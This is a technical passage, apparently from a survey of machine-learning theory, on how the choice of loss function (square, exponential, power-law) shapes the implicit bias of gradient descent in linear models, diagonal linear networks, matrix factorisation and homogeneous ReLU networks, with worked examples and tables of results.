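The previous section showed that a loss with a power-law tail can converge to a direction with a much smaller margin than the best. That worst case does not arise on high-dimensional random data. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* proves that, for a broad class of convex losses that includes power-law ones, the limiting direction of gradient descent differs from that of the minimum-norm interpolator by at most a constant times

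$$\max\left\{ \sqrt{n/d_2},\; n/d_\infty \right\}.$$

This goes to zero once both effective dimensions are much larger than $n$, without the extra factor of $\log n$, but the agreement is then only approximate.

Exact agreement requires a much stricter condition under a power-law loss. An interpolator gives every example the same $z$, so the loss has the same derivative at every example. Under a power-law loss, the limit can have equal values of $z$ only if the coefficients $\lambda_n$ are also equal. That requires $Ky$ to be a multiple of $y$, which is almost never true of random data. An exponential-type loss is less restrictive, because unequal coefficients shift the values of $z$ only by a fixed amount.

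For the orthogonal inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$, the weights approach the direction $(1, 0.5, 0)$ under both the exponential loss and the square loss. Under a loss with tail $1/z$, they approach $(1, 0.79, 0)$, about 12° away.

In the paper's simulations, with 100 examples and up to 5,000 dimensions, the distance to the minimum-norm interpolator stayed within the proved bound for exponential, logistic and power-law losses. Even the exponential-type losses did not match the interpolator exactly, because gradient descent ran for at most 1,000 steps. The paper also covers cross-entropy with $C$ classes, where the matching square-loss solution is trained on labels of $1 - 1/C$ for the correct class and $-1/C$ for the others.

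Near-orthogonality has a similar effect in very small ReLU networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* finds that training them with the square loss ends close to the minimum-norm solution, but not exactly at it.

### The loss at test time

The algorithm minimises the training loss, while the test loss measures error on new inputs. In classification, the test loss counts wrong signs, and in regression it squares the distance between the output and the true value. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that the same minimum-norm solution can do well at classification and fail at regression.

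Their Fourier model shows why. Let the true function be $\cos(x)$. On evenly spaced training points, many cosines of higher frequency take exactly the same values as $\cos(x)$, so the data cannot tell them apart. Suppose there are $M$ of these look-alikes, each with weight 1, and that the true feature has a larger weight $\lambda$. The interpolator puts a coefficient $a$ on the true feature and $b$ on each look-alike, and minimises $a^2/\lambda + Mb^2$ subject to $a + Mb = 1$. The solution is

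$$a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + M}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\lambda + M}.$$

Away from the training points, the look-alikes take different values and largely cancel. Their sum has standard deviation $b\sqrt M$. Muthukumar and colleagues call $a$ the survival of the signal and $b\sqrt M$ the contamination.

With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $M = 10{,}000$, survival is 0.091 and contamination is 0.0091. The outputs are about eleven times too small, which makes them useless for regression, but their signs are nearly always right because the surviving signal is ten times larger than the contamination. Regression needs $\lambda$ to be much larger than $M$, while classification only needs it to be much larger than $\sqrt M$.

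For Gaussian features, with a true signal of variance 1 that depends on a single feature, the two test errors have exact formulas in terms of survival $S$ and contamination $C$:

$$\text{regression error} = (1 - S)^2 + C^2, \qquad \text{classification error} = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{S}{C}.$$

The numbers above give a regression error of 0.83, where always answering zero would score 1, and a classification error of 3.2%.

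Muthukumar and colleagues then let the dataset grow, with $d = n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ have a larger variance than the rest. A third exponent, $q$, controls the difference in variance, and a higher $q$ means a smaller difference and a higher effective dimension. The table gives the limits for $p = 3/2$ and $r = 1/2$, alongside the result of Hsu and colleagues on support vectors. The regression error is for the interpolator of the real-valued outputs and the classification error is for the interpolator of their signs, though interpolating the real-valued outputs would give the same classification error in the limit.

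| $q$ | Every example a support vector | Regression error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | not guaranteed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |

The boundary at $q = 0.5$ is the same for support vectors and for regression, so in this model regression fails on the same data for which the two losses provably choose the same classifier. When $q$ is above 0.75, the losses still choose the same classifier, but it does no better than random guessing. This includes the case where all features have the same variance ($q = 1$), which has the simplest threshold, $2n\log n$. Only the range between 0.5 and 0.75 gives theoretical support to Hui and Belkin's finding that networks trained with the square loss classify about as well as those trained with cross-entropy.

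The result is also evidence against using the margin alone to explain good test accuracy. Muthukumar and colleagues kept the training set at 32 examples and added either independent features with equal variance or noisy copies of a single hidden signal. The margin grew in both cases, but test error rose with the independent features and fell with the noisy copies. The standard margin-based bound on test error stayed above 1 throughout, so it was uninformative.

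Training on signs also causes a problem for regression, because a sign contains no information about the size of the output. Even where the signal would otherwise be recovered in full, interpolating noiseless binary labels multiplies a signal of variance 1 by $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) proved in *Task Shift* that such a solution cannot predict the real-valued outputs unless the true signal has one particular size.

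A little regression data can correct it, however. If the true signal uses only $t$ features, the classifier's $t$ largest weights identify them. Refitting those weights on $m$ noisy regression examples gives an error of order $t/m$, and if the outputs are noiseless, $t$ examples recover the signal exactly. The method can work even when the original solution fails at both classification and regression.

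## Diagonal linear networks and matrix factorisation

With one training example, a plain linear model that starts from zero learns the same classifier under both losses. For the input $(2,1)$ with target 2, gradient flow on the square loss stops at $(0.8, 0.4)$. Under the exponential loss with label $+1$, the weights grow forever in the same direction. The losses start to give different classifiers when each weight of the linear model is built from products of trainable numbers, as in a network with several layers.

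The smallest model of this kind is the two-layer diagonal linear network. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2,$$

and gradient descent adjusts the numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$ instead of $w_i$. Each input has its own hidden units, with no connections to the other inputs, so the weight matrices of the two layers are diagonal. The squares appear because a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights stay equal if they start equal. Having two squares allows $w_i$ to take either sign, and allows training to start from $w = 0$ with $u$ and $v$ of any size. Below, every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same positive number $\alpha$, the starting scale.

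This network represents the same functions as a linear model, so any change in the solution comes from how gradient descent moves $u$ and $v$.

### One curve for both losses

Let $g$ be minus the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so that $g$ is positive when the output is too low. On the single input $x = (2,1)$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2 g\, x_i u_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -2 g\, x_i v_i .$$

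Each number grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size. Writing $s$ for four times the integral of $g$ over the training so far, the solution is $u_i = \alpha e^{x_i s/2}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-x_i s/2}$, and therefore

$$w = 2\alpha^2 (\sinh 2s,\ \sinh s), \qquad \sinh z = \tfrac12 (e^z - e^{-z}).$$

When $s$ is small, $\sinh 2s$ is about twice $\sinh s$, so the weights point along $(2,1)$, as in the linear model. When $s$ is large, the first weight is bigger than the second by a factor of about $e^s$, so the weights point almost along $(1,0)$. Weights along $(1,0)$ have the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of their absolute values) for a given output, because the first feature gives twice as much output per unit of weight.

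Both losses move the weights along this curve. Under the square loss the weights stop where $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$, but under the exponential loss they never stop. The stopping point for the square loss depends on $\alpha$, because a smaller $\alpha$ needs a larger $s$ to reach an output of 2. For $\alpha = 1$ the weights stop at $(0.80, 0.39)$, close to the minimum-norm interpolator $(0.8, 0.4)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ they stop at $(0.95, 0.10)$, and for $\alpha = 0.01$ at $(0.995, 0.010)$, close to the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, $(1, 0)$.

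### What the square loss minimises

With several training examples, the same calculation gives $w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(\sum_n \nu_n x_{n,i})$, where $\nu_n$ adds up the pushes from example $n$. Inverting the sinh,

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) = \sum_n \nu_n x_{n,i} .$$

In a linear model the weights themselves are a combination of the training inputs, and this makes them the minimum-norm interpolator. Here a curved function of the weights is such a combination. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, looked for the function whose slope in $w_i$ equals the left-hand side. Integrating gives

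$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z \operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2} .$$

The equation for the weights is then the first-order condition for minimising $Q_\alpha$ among interpolators. Since $Q_\alpha$ is convex, gradient flow ends at the interpolator that minimises $Q_\alpha$ whenever the square loss goes to zero.

When $\alpha$ is large, every ratio $w_i/\alpha^2$ is small and $q(z) \approx z^2/4$, so $Q_\alpha$ is approximately proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ norm. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the ratios are huge and $q(z)$ grows like $|z| \log |z|$. The logarithm is then close to $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ for every weight of ordinary size, so $Q_\alpha$ is almost proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm.

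Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to come close to the $\ell_2$ solution, but that for some problems $\alpha$ must be exponentially small to come close to the $\ell_1$ solution. The example above does not show this, because its second weight ends up at about $\alpha$. If the input is $(2, 1.9)$ instead, the two features are almost equally useful, and the second weight ends up at roughly $\alpha^{0.1}$. Making it a tenth of the first requires $\alpha \approx 10^{-10}$.

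The choice of $\alpha$ matters most when only a few features are relevant. If the inputs are Gaussian with $d$ features and the target depends on $r$ of them, the $\ell_1$ solution predicts well from on the order of $r \log d$ examples, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$. A small $\alpha$ therefore gives better predictions, but it slows training because it starts the weights near $u = v = 0$, a saddle point where the gradient vanishes. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest $\alpha$ that still predicts well. In their experiments with deep non-linear networks, the standard starting scales were about as large as they could be while still predicting well.

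Unlike in a linear model, gradient flow here does not select the interpolator whose $u$ and $v$ are closest to their initial values. Woodworth and colleagues derived the function that choosing the closest interpolator would minimise. As $\alpha$ shrinks, that function approaches the $\ell_1$ norm much faster than the one gradient flow minimises.

If the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at different sizes for different features, the large-$\alpha$ limit becomes a weighted $\ell_2$ norm that penalises features less if they start larger. The small-$\alpha$ limit is still the plain $\ell_1$ norm. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyses the effect of the balance between layers at initialisation. If a hidden unit's incoming weight starts at $a$ and its outgoing weight at $b$, then $a^2 + b^2$ replaces $2\alpha^2$ in the formula for $w$. A network with $b = 0$ and a large $a$ therefore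 behaves like one with a large initialisation, even though the product $ab$ is zero.

The $\ell_1$ preference also depends on the diagonal structure. In a fully connected two-layer linear network, gradient flow from a very small initialisation instead minimises the $\ell_2$ norm, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022).

### Where the exponential loss is at a realistic training loss

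Under the exponential loss, $s$ keeps growing, so the ratio $w_2/w_1 = 1/(2\cosh s)$ goes to zero from any start. The limiting direction is the $\ell_1$ max-margin solution, the weights with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm that give every example $z \geq 1$. Unlike under the square loss, $\alpha$ does not affect this limit. The table shows the ratio at different points of training, where 0.5 corresponds to the $\ell_2$ solution and 0 to the $\ell_1$ solution.

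| $w_2/w_1$ at | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square loss, end of training | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Exponential loss of $10^{-2}$ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Exponential loss of $10^{-10}$ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Exponential loss of $10^{-100}$ | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Exponential loss, limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

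For $\alpha = 1$ the ratio reaches 0.1 only at a loss of about $10^{-89}$. No training run gets there, because 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a number that small and, with fixed steps, the loss falls only slightly faster than $1/t$. On the new input $(1, -2.5)$, the classifier's answer changes from $-1$ to $+1$ when the ratio drops below 0.4, which happens at a loss of about $10^{-4}$ for $\alpha = 1$ and about $10^{-391}$ for $\alpha = 10$. Under the square loss, the answer never changes for either $\alpha$.

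These numbers come from setting $u_i = \alpha + \delta$ and $v_i = \alpha - \delta$, which gives $w_i = 4\alpha\delta$. The relative change in $u_i$ is then $\delta/\alpha = w_i/(4\alpha^2)$. If it is tiny, the gradient of the output with respect to $u$ and $v$ hardly changes during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at the start. Theorists call this the kernel regime. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

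Training can reach zero square loss with a bounded $w$, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the network in the kernel regime throughout training. Reducing the exponential loss to $\epsilon$ requires an output of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the relative change in the weights is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)/\alpha^2$, which is no longer small once $\epsilon$ falls to about $\exp(-\alpha^2)$. In a diagonal network of depth $D$, where $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$, the same argument gives a threshold of about $\exp(-\alpha^D)$.

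Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, turned this into theorems. They let $\alpha$ go to infinity and the final loss $\epsilon$ go to zero together, and the outcome depends on how fast $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows compared with $\alpha^D$:

- If it grows more slowly, the network stays in the kernel regime and its direction approaches the $\ell_2$ max-margin solution.
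- If the ratio $\alpha^D/\log(1/\epsilon)$ settles at a number $\mu$, the direction approaches the weights that minimise $Q$ subject to $z \geq 1$ on every example, with $\mu$ in the place of $\alpha^2$ when $D = 2$.
- If it grows faster, the direction approaches the $\ell_1$ max-margin solution.

Under cross-entropy, the order of the two limits therefore matters. Taking $\alpha$ to infinity first and then training time gives the $\ell_2$ solution. Taking training time to infinity first, at each fixed $\alpha$, gives the $\ell_1$ solution for $D = 2$, however large $\alpha$ then becomes. Under the square loss, both orders give the same solution. The dependence on order under cross-entropy reconciles proofs that a large initialisation leads to the kernel regime with proofs that the initialisation does not affect the final solution.

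The losses in their simulations were as extreme as in the one-example case. On three training points in three dimensions with $\alpha = 100$, the classifier began to leave the $\ell_2$ direction only once the loss had fallen to about $10^{-8700}$. With $\alpha = 1$, it got close to the $\ell_1$ limit only at a loss of about $10^{-434}$. At a realistic starting scale and loss, the classifier was usually between the two limits and not well described by either. With a small $\alpha$, the path headed fairly directly for the $\ell_1$ solution without passing near the $\ell_2$ one.

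The second and third theorems assume that examples beyond the margin stay beyond it throughout late training. This can fail when the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions have different support vectors. In one such simulation, training left the path that $Q$ predicts even from very large initialisations. If several weight vectors tie for the largest $\ell_1$ margin, which one training approaches still depends on the initialisation.

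### Deeper diagonal networks

Adding layers widens the difference between the two losses. Under the square loss, Woodworth and colleagues find that training from a very small initialisation leads to the minimum $\ell_1$ interpolator at every depth. With three or more layers, the initialisation no longer needs to be exponentially small. It only has to shrink as a power of the desired accuracy, which makes the minimum $\ell_1$ solution much easier to reach in practice.

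Under the exponential loss, the limit depends on depth. A general margin theorem for homogeneous networks, covered in the next section, implies that the relevant measure is $\sum_i |w_i|^{2/D}$. This is the $\ell_1$ norm for $D = 2$, and it favours sparse solutions more strongly as $D$ grows. An explicit penalty on the squared norm of $u$ and $v$ would lead to the same measure. The measure is not convex for $D > 2$, so training may stop at a stationary point that is not the global minimum. Moroshko and colleagues show a three-layer case with such a local minimum, and training converged to it from small initialisations. The claim that the limit under the exponential loss does not depend on the initialisation is therefore safe only for two layers.

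Moroshko and colleagues also find that deeper networks need not be trained as accurately to approach the $\ell_1$ solution. For the learned solution to be within a distance $\delta$ of it, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ must be about $\alpha^2 e^{1/\delta}$ with two layers, but only about $\alpha^D$ times a power of $1/\delta$ with $D > 2$ layers.

The square-loss result for deep networks assumed that all the weights start equal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, drop this assumption and follow the whole course of training in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. They show that the network learns features in steps. While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and each feature grows at a speed set by its correlation with the remaining error. Once one feature reaches visible size, the network quickly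 lowers the loss as far as it can with that feature alone. This changes the remaining error, and so the speeds at which the other features grow. When the next feature emerges, the network refits all the active features without letting any of them change sign. This repeats until the error is zero.

The final solution minimises a modified $\ell_1$ norm,

$$\sum_i \left( t_i^+ w_i^+ + t_i^- w_i^- \right),$$

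where $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $w_i$. The penalty $t_i^+$ is proportional to the time that feature $i$ needs to grow to visible size at unit speed in the positive direction, and $t_i^-$ is the same for the negative direction.

With two layers, growth is exponential, and a feature that starts at size $\alpha c_i$ takes a time of about $\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/c_i)$ to escape. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the first term dominates, so the penalty becomes the same for all features and reduces to the plain $\ell_1$ norm. With three layers, the escape time is proportional to $1/(\alpha c_i)$, so a feature that starts twice as large escapes in half the time, however small $\alpha$ is. The relative sizes of the starting weights therefore affect the solution even in the limit.

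The effect can change which features the network uses. Zhao and colleagues give an example with four features, in which the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm has weights of 1.43 on the third feature and −0.20 on the fourth. Halving the penalty on the first feature changes the best solution to 1.0 on the first and −0.71 on the fourth. Both solutions are sparse and fit the data, so sparsity alone does not determine which one a deep network will learn. The theory covers only gradient flow from infinitesimal initialisation, and their simulation used an initialisation scale of $10^{-60}$.

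### Matrix factorisation under the square loss

In matrix factorisation the model is a matrix $W$, and the training data are linear measurements of it, for example a few of its entries. Gradient descent trains two factors with $W = UV^\top$, or a single factor with $W = UU^\top$. The factored model is a two-layer linear network with several outputs, and it reduces to a diagonal network when all the matrices are diagonal. The singular values of $W$ (the amounts by which it stretches space along its principal directions) correspond to the $|w_i|$ of a diagonal network. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm, their sum, corresponds to the $\ell_1$ norm.

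In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient flow from a full-rank start leads to the interpolating matrix with the smallest nuclear norm as the start shrinks to zero. In one experiment they took 300 random measurements of a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent from a start near zero recovered the matrix well, although the model did not limit the rank. With only 25 measurements recovery was impossible, but the solution still had a low nuclear norm.

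They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. $W$ at any time is then the starting matrix multiplied on both sides by the exponential of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices, and the weights play the same role as the $\nu_n$ above. When the measurement matrices do not commute, as when each measurement is a single entry of the matrix, the order of the updates matters, and training can reach matrices that do not have this form.

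Woodworth and colleagues extended the commuting case to larger starts. The function $Q$, applied to the singular values, describes the outcome from the nuclear norm at small starts to the Frobenius norm, the $\ell_2$ norm of the entries, at large ones. The width $k$ of the factors, their number of columns, also matters. If the entries of $U$ and $V$ start as independent random numbers of size $\alpha$, the entries of $UV^\top$ have size about $\alpha^2\sqrt{k}$. The regime depends on a larger quantity, about $\alpha^2 k$, so a very wide factorisation can be in the kernel regime even though its initial output is close to zero.

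Outside the commuting case the conjecture runs into trouble. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, study the completion of a two-by-two matrix with one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm is smallest, at 2, when the missing entry $W_{11}$ is 0. Every completion has determinant −1, but under gradient flow from a balanced start (one whose layers match in size), the determinant of $W$ never changes sign. If it starts positive, $W_{11} W_{22} > W_{12} W_{21}$ throughout training. As the loss falls, $W_{12} W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $|W_{11}|$ must grow without limit. When the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) reaches $10^{-6}$, $|W_{11}|$ is above 700.

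Every norm of $W$ therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. $W$ also gets closer to being rank 1, because one singular value grows and the other vanishes. Under common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and a smaller initialisation scale does not change the determinant's sign.

In this example, the square loss can reach zero at finite weights, yet half of the random starts still send the weights to infinity, so the usual contrast between the losses fails here. The data are special, but changing them weakens the effect only gradually. If the observed 0 is replaced with 0.01, a positive determinant requires the missing entry to be at least 100, whereas minimising the nuclear norm would make it 0.01. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, also observe that the preference for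 low rank persists when the factors grow without bound.

The conjecture assumes that training converges, so a diverging example does not strictly refute it. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found a counterexample with a finite limit, the completion of

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & 100 \\ ? & ? & 100 & ? \\ 1 & 100 & ? & ? \\ 100 & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

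by a matrix of the form $UU^\top$. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 400, and a matrix of rank 2 attains it. Gradient flow from a tiny start instead reaches the rank-1 matrix $aa^\top$ with $a = (1, 100, 1, 100)$, whose nuclear norm is 20,002.

Li and colleagues explain this with a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. It first searches for the best fit among matrices of rank 1. If the loss is still above its minimum, it adds a small component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and continues with rank 2, and so on. They show that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows the same path.

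The simplest case is when all entries of the matrix are observed. If the target has eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and training starts from $\alpha$ times the identity matrix, component $i$ stays near zero and then jumps to $\mu_i$ at about $t = \log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$. With eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the first component appears at $t \approx 2.3$ and the second at $t \approx 6.9$. In the four-by-four example, the first component already fits all the observed entries, so the rank stays at 1.

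Zhao and colleagues point out that greedy low-rank learning does not carry over to diagonal networks, although they too learn in steps. In a diagonal network, features that have not yet emerged keep the progress they made in earlier phases, and training ends at the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which a greedy search need not find. So neither rank nor nuclear norm describes the selected solution in every case. Greedy low-rank learning is probably the better description for matrix completion, and the nuclear norm is exact when the measurements commute.

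More layers make the low-rank preference stronger. Li and colleagues prove that with three or more factors, training follows the greedy path, at least early on, from much less extreme starting points than with two. In Razin and Cohen's experiments, the missing entry also grew more clearly with three layers than with two. *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* traces the effect of depth to coupling between different parts of the matrix during training. It proves that when the observations are arranged in diagonal blocks, networks of depth three or more always have this coupling unless they start diagonal.

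### Matrix factorisation under the exponential loss

For classification, each example is a matrix $X_n$ with a label $y_n = \pm 1$, and the output is the inner product of $W = UU^\top$ with $X_n$. In their 2018 paper on optimisation geometry, Gunasekar and colleagues proved a result for the exponential loss that does not need a tiny start or infinitely small steps. From any full-rank start, and with any step sizes that bring the loss to zero, the direction of $U$ approaches a stationary point of

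$$\min_U \|U\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n \langle UU^\top, X_n \rangle \geq 1 \ \text{ for every } n .$$

Since $\|U\|^2$ equals the nuclear norm of $UU^\top$, the best solution of this problem is the nuclear-norm max-margin classifier.

The theorem assumes that $U$ and the gradients both converge in direction, and it guarantees only a first-order stationary point. Gunasekar and colleagues expect training to converge to the nuclear-norm max-margin classifier itself, but they did not prove this.

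Soudry and colleagues attribute the simpler answer to the weights growing without bound, which cancels the influence of the initialisation. Results for diagonal networks suggest that this can take a lot of training. These networks are a special case of matrix factorisation, so in some matrix problems an initialisation of ordinary size still affects the classifier at a loss of $10^{-10}$.

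## Deep ReLU networks under cross-entropy and the exponential loss

Matrix factorisations and diagonal networks are both homogeneous, and homogeneity alone determines much of how training behaves in its late phase under exponential-type losses. Lyu and Li proved this for any homogeneous network, including deep ReLU networks without bias terms. Their theorem holds at any width and from any initialisation, provided the loss becomes small enough during training. For the exponential loss summed over the training set, small enough means below 1. Every term $e^{-z_n}$ is then below 1, so every $z_n$ is positive and the network classifies every example correctly.

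From that moment on, under gradient flow, the loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights goes to infinity. Meanwhile a slightly altered version of the margin, the smoothed margin, never falls:

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The numerator of the smoothed margin, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, approximates the smallest $z$. With $N$ examples, the loss lies between $e^{-\min z}$ and $N e^{-\min z}$, so $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is within $\log N$ of $\min z$. The smoothed margin therefore differs from the true margin by at most $\log N / \|\theta\|^L$, which vanishes as the weights grow. The true margin can decrease temporarily, but its overall trend is upward. Any limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem.

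### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof compares the growth of the norm with the fall of the loss. Write $\rho = \|\theta\|$. Homogeneity means that $z_n(c\theta) = c^L z_n(\theta)$, and differentiating in $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $\theta \cdot \nabla z_n = L z_n$ (Euler's theorem). Gradient flow on the exponential loss moves the weights by $d\theta/dt = \sum_n e^{-z_n} \nabla z_n$, so

$$\frac12 \frac{d\rho^2}{dt} = \theta \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = L \sum_n e^{-z_n} z_n .$$

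The outputs thus fix how fast the norm grows. No single term $e^{-z_n}$ exceeds the total loss, so every $z_n$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, and

$$\frac12 \frac{d\rho^2}{dt} \;\geq\; L\, \mathcal L \log\frac1{\mathcal L} .$$

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. Part of that speed changes the length of the weight vector and the rest turns it. Keeping only the part that changes the length,

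$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt} = \left\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\|^2 \geq \left(\frac{d\rho}{dt}\right)^2 = \frac12 \frac{d\rho^2}{dt} \cdot \frac{d \log\rho}{dt} .$$

Now divide both sides by $\mathcal L \log(1/\mathcal L)$. The left side becomes the derivative of $\log\log(1/\mathcal L)$, and the bound on the growth of the norm puts a factor of at least $L$ on the right:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log\log\frac1{\mathcal L} \;\geq\; L\, \frac{d\log\rho}{dt} .$$

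In relative terms, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ grows at least as fast as $\rho^L$, so their ratio cannot fall.

The KKT conditions come from the turning motion that the last step dropped. The smoothed margin strictly increases whenever the weights turn, but it is bounded above, so the weights can turn only a limited amount while $\log\rho$ grows without bound. There must therefore be arbitrarily late times at which they hardly turn. At these times the weights nearly point along $\sum_n e^{-z_n} y_n \nabla f(\theta; x_n)$, a combination with non-negative coefficients. Examples beyond the margin drop out of this combination in the limit, as in a linear model, so the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions.

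The argument still allows the direction to keep moving among KKT points forever. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles endlessly while the loss goes to zero. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard layers such as convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, which belong to a class of functions that cannot oscillate infinitely often. The normalised weights of such a network trace a curve of finite length, so their direction converges, and so does the network's prediction on every input, up to scale. If the network is also smooth enough, the gradient ends up pointing in the same direction as the weights.

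### The step that fails for the square loss

Euler's theorem does not depend on the loss, so it also gives the growth of the norm under the square loss:

$$\frac12 \frac{d\rho^2}{dt} = 2L \sum_n z_n (1 - z_n) .$$

Under the square loss, the weights stop growing once every $z_n$ equals 1, and any example with $z_n > 1$ pushes the weights to shrink. The proof fails at the bound $z_n \geq \log(1/\mathcal L)$, because a tiny square loss means the outputs are close to 1, not that they are large. The ratio $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\rho^L$ still goes to infinity, since the loss reaches zero at a finite norm, but it no longer approximates the margin.

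A network with two weights shows the difference. Let $f(x) = vwx$, with one training input $x = 1$ and label $+1$. The margin is $vw/(v^2 + w^2)$, which is largest, at 0.5, when $v = w$. Gradient flow keeps $v^2 - w^2$ constant under either loss. If training starts at $(v, w) = (3, 0.5)$, the initial output is 1.5 and the initial margin is 0.16.

- The square loss lowers the output to 1 and stops there. The margin has fallen to 0.11.
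- The exponential loss raises the output forever. The margin is 0.38 when the output is 5 and 0.46 when it is 10, and it approaches 0.5.

When the input is a single number, all these weights give the same classifier. In larger networks, the balance between weights can change predictions, as it did in the diagonal networks.

### Experiments with extremely small losses

Lyu and Li also show that the loss falls like $1/(t (\log t)^{2 - 2/L})$ and the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The outputs therefore grow like $\log t$ at any depth, just as in a linear model. Doubling the norm of a four-layer network requires raising the training time to the 16th power.

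In 2019, Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network, with bias terms only in the first layer, on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They divided the learning rate by the current loss to see the margin grow within a feasible time, and measured the network at five points during training. In the table, the margin is the smallest gap between the score of the correct class and that of any wrong class, divided by the product of the layers' norms.

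| Epochs | Training loss | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the margin after 10,000 epochs was only about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Networks with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover, behaved the same way, as did VGGNet-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. These runs trained ReLU networks on small random batches, which is also outside the theorem because it covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow.

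The margin grew 21-fold, but test accuracy did not improve. The network did become more robust, withstanding larger deliberate changes to its input images on both training and test sets, although most of this gain came before epoch 935. Lyu and Li left open why test accuracy stayed flat while the margin grew. MNIST is a weak test because a network at 99.3% accuracy has little room to improve, but the result fits the earlier evidence that margin alone explains test accuracy poorly.

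Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margins of all the CIFAR training images in two networks. One was a homogeneous version of AlexNet, which their theorem covers. The other was DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has bias terms and skip connections (links that bypass a layer). The margin curves stabilized in both networks.

### KKT points with small margins

A KKT point can be a bad solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU units and two training inputs, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labeled $+1$. Suppose that initially the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second unit has zero gradient, so it never changes. The first unit's weights grow without bound, and its input weights turn toward $(0, 1)$,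 the only direction that gives both inputs the same positive output.

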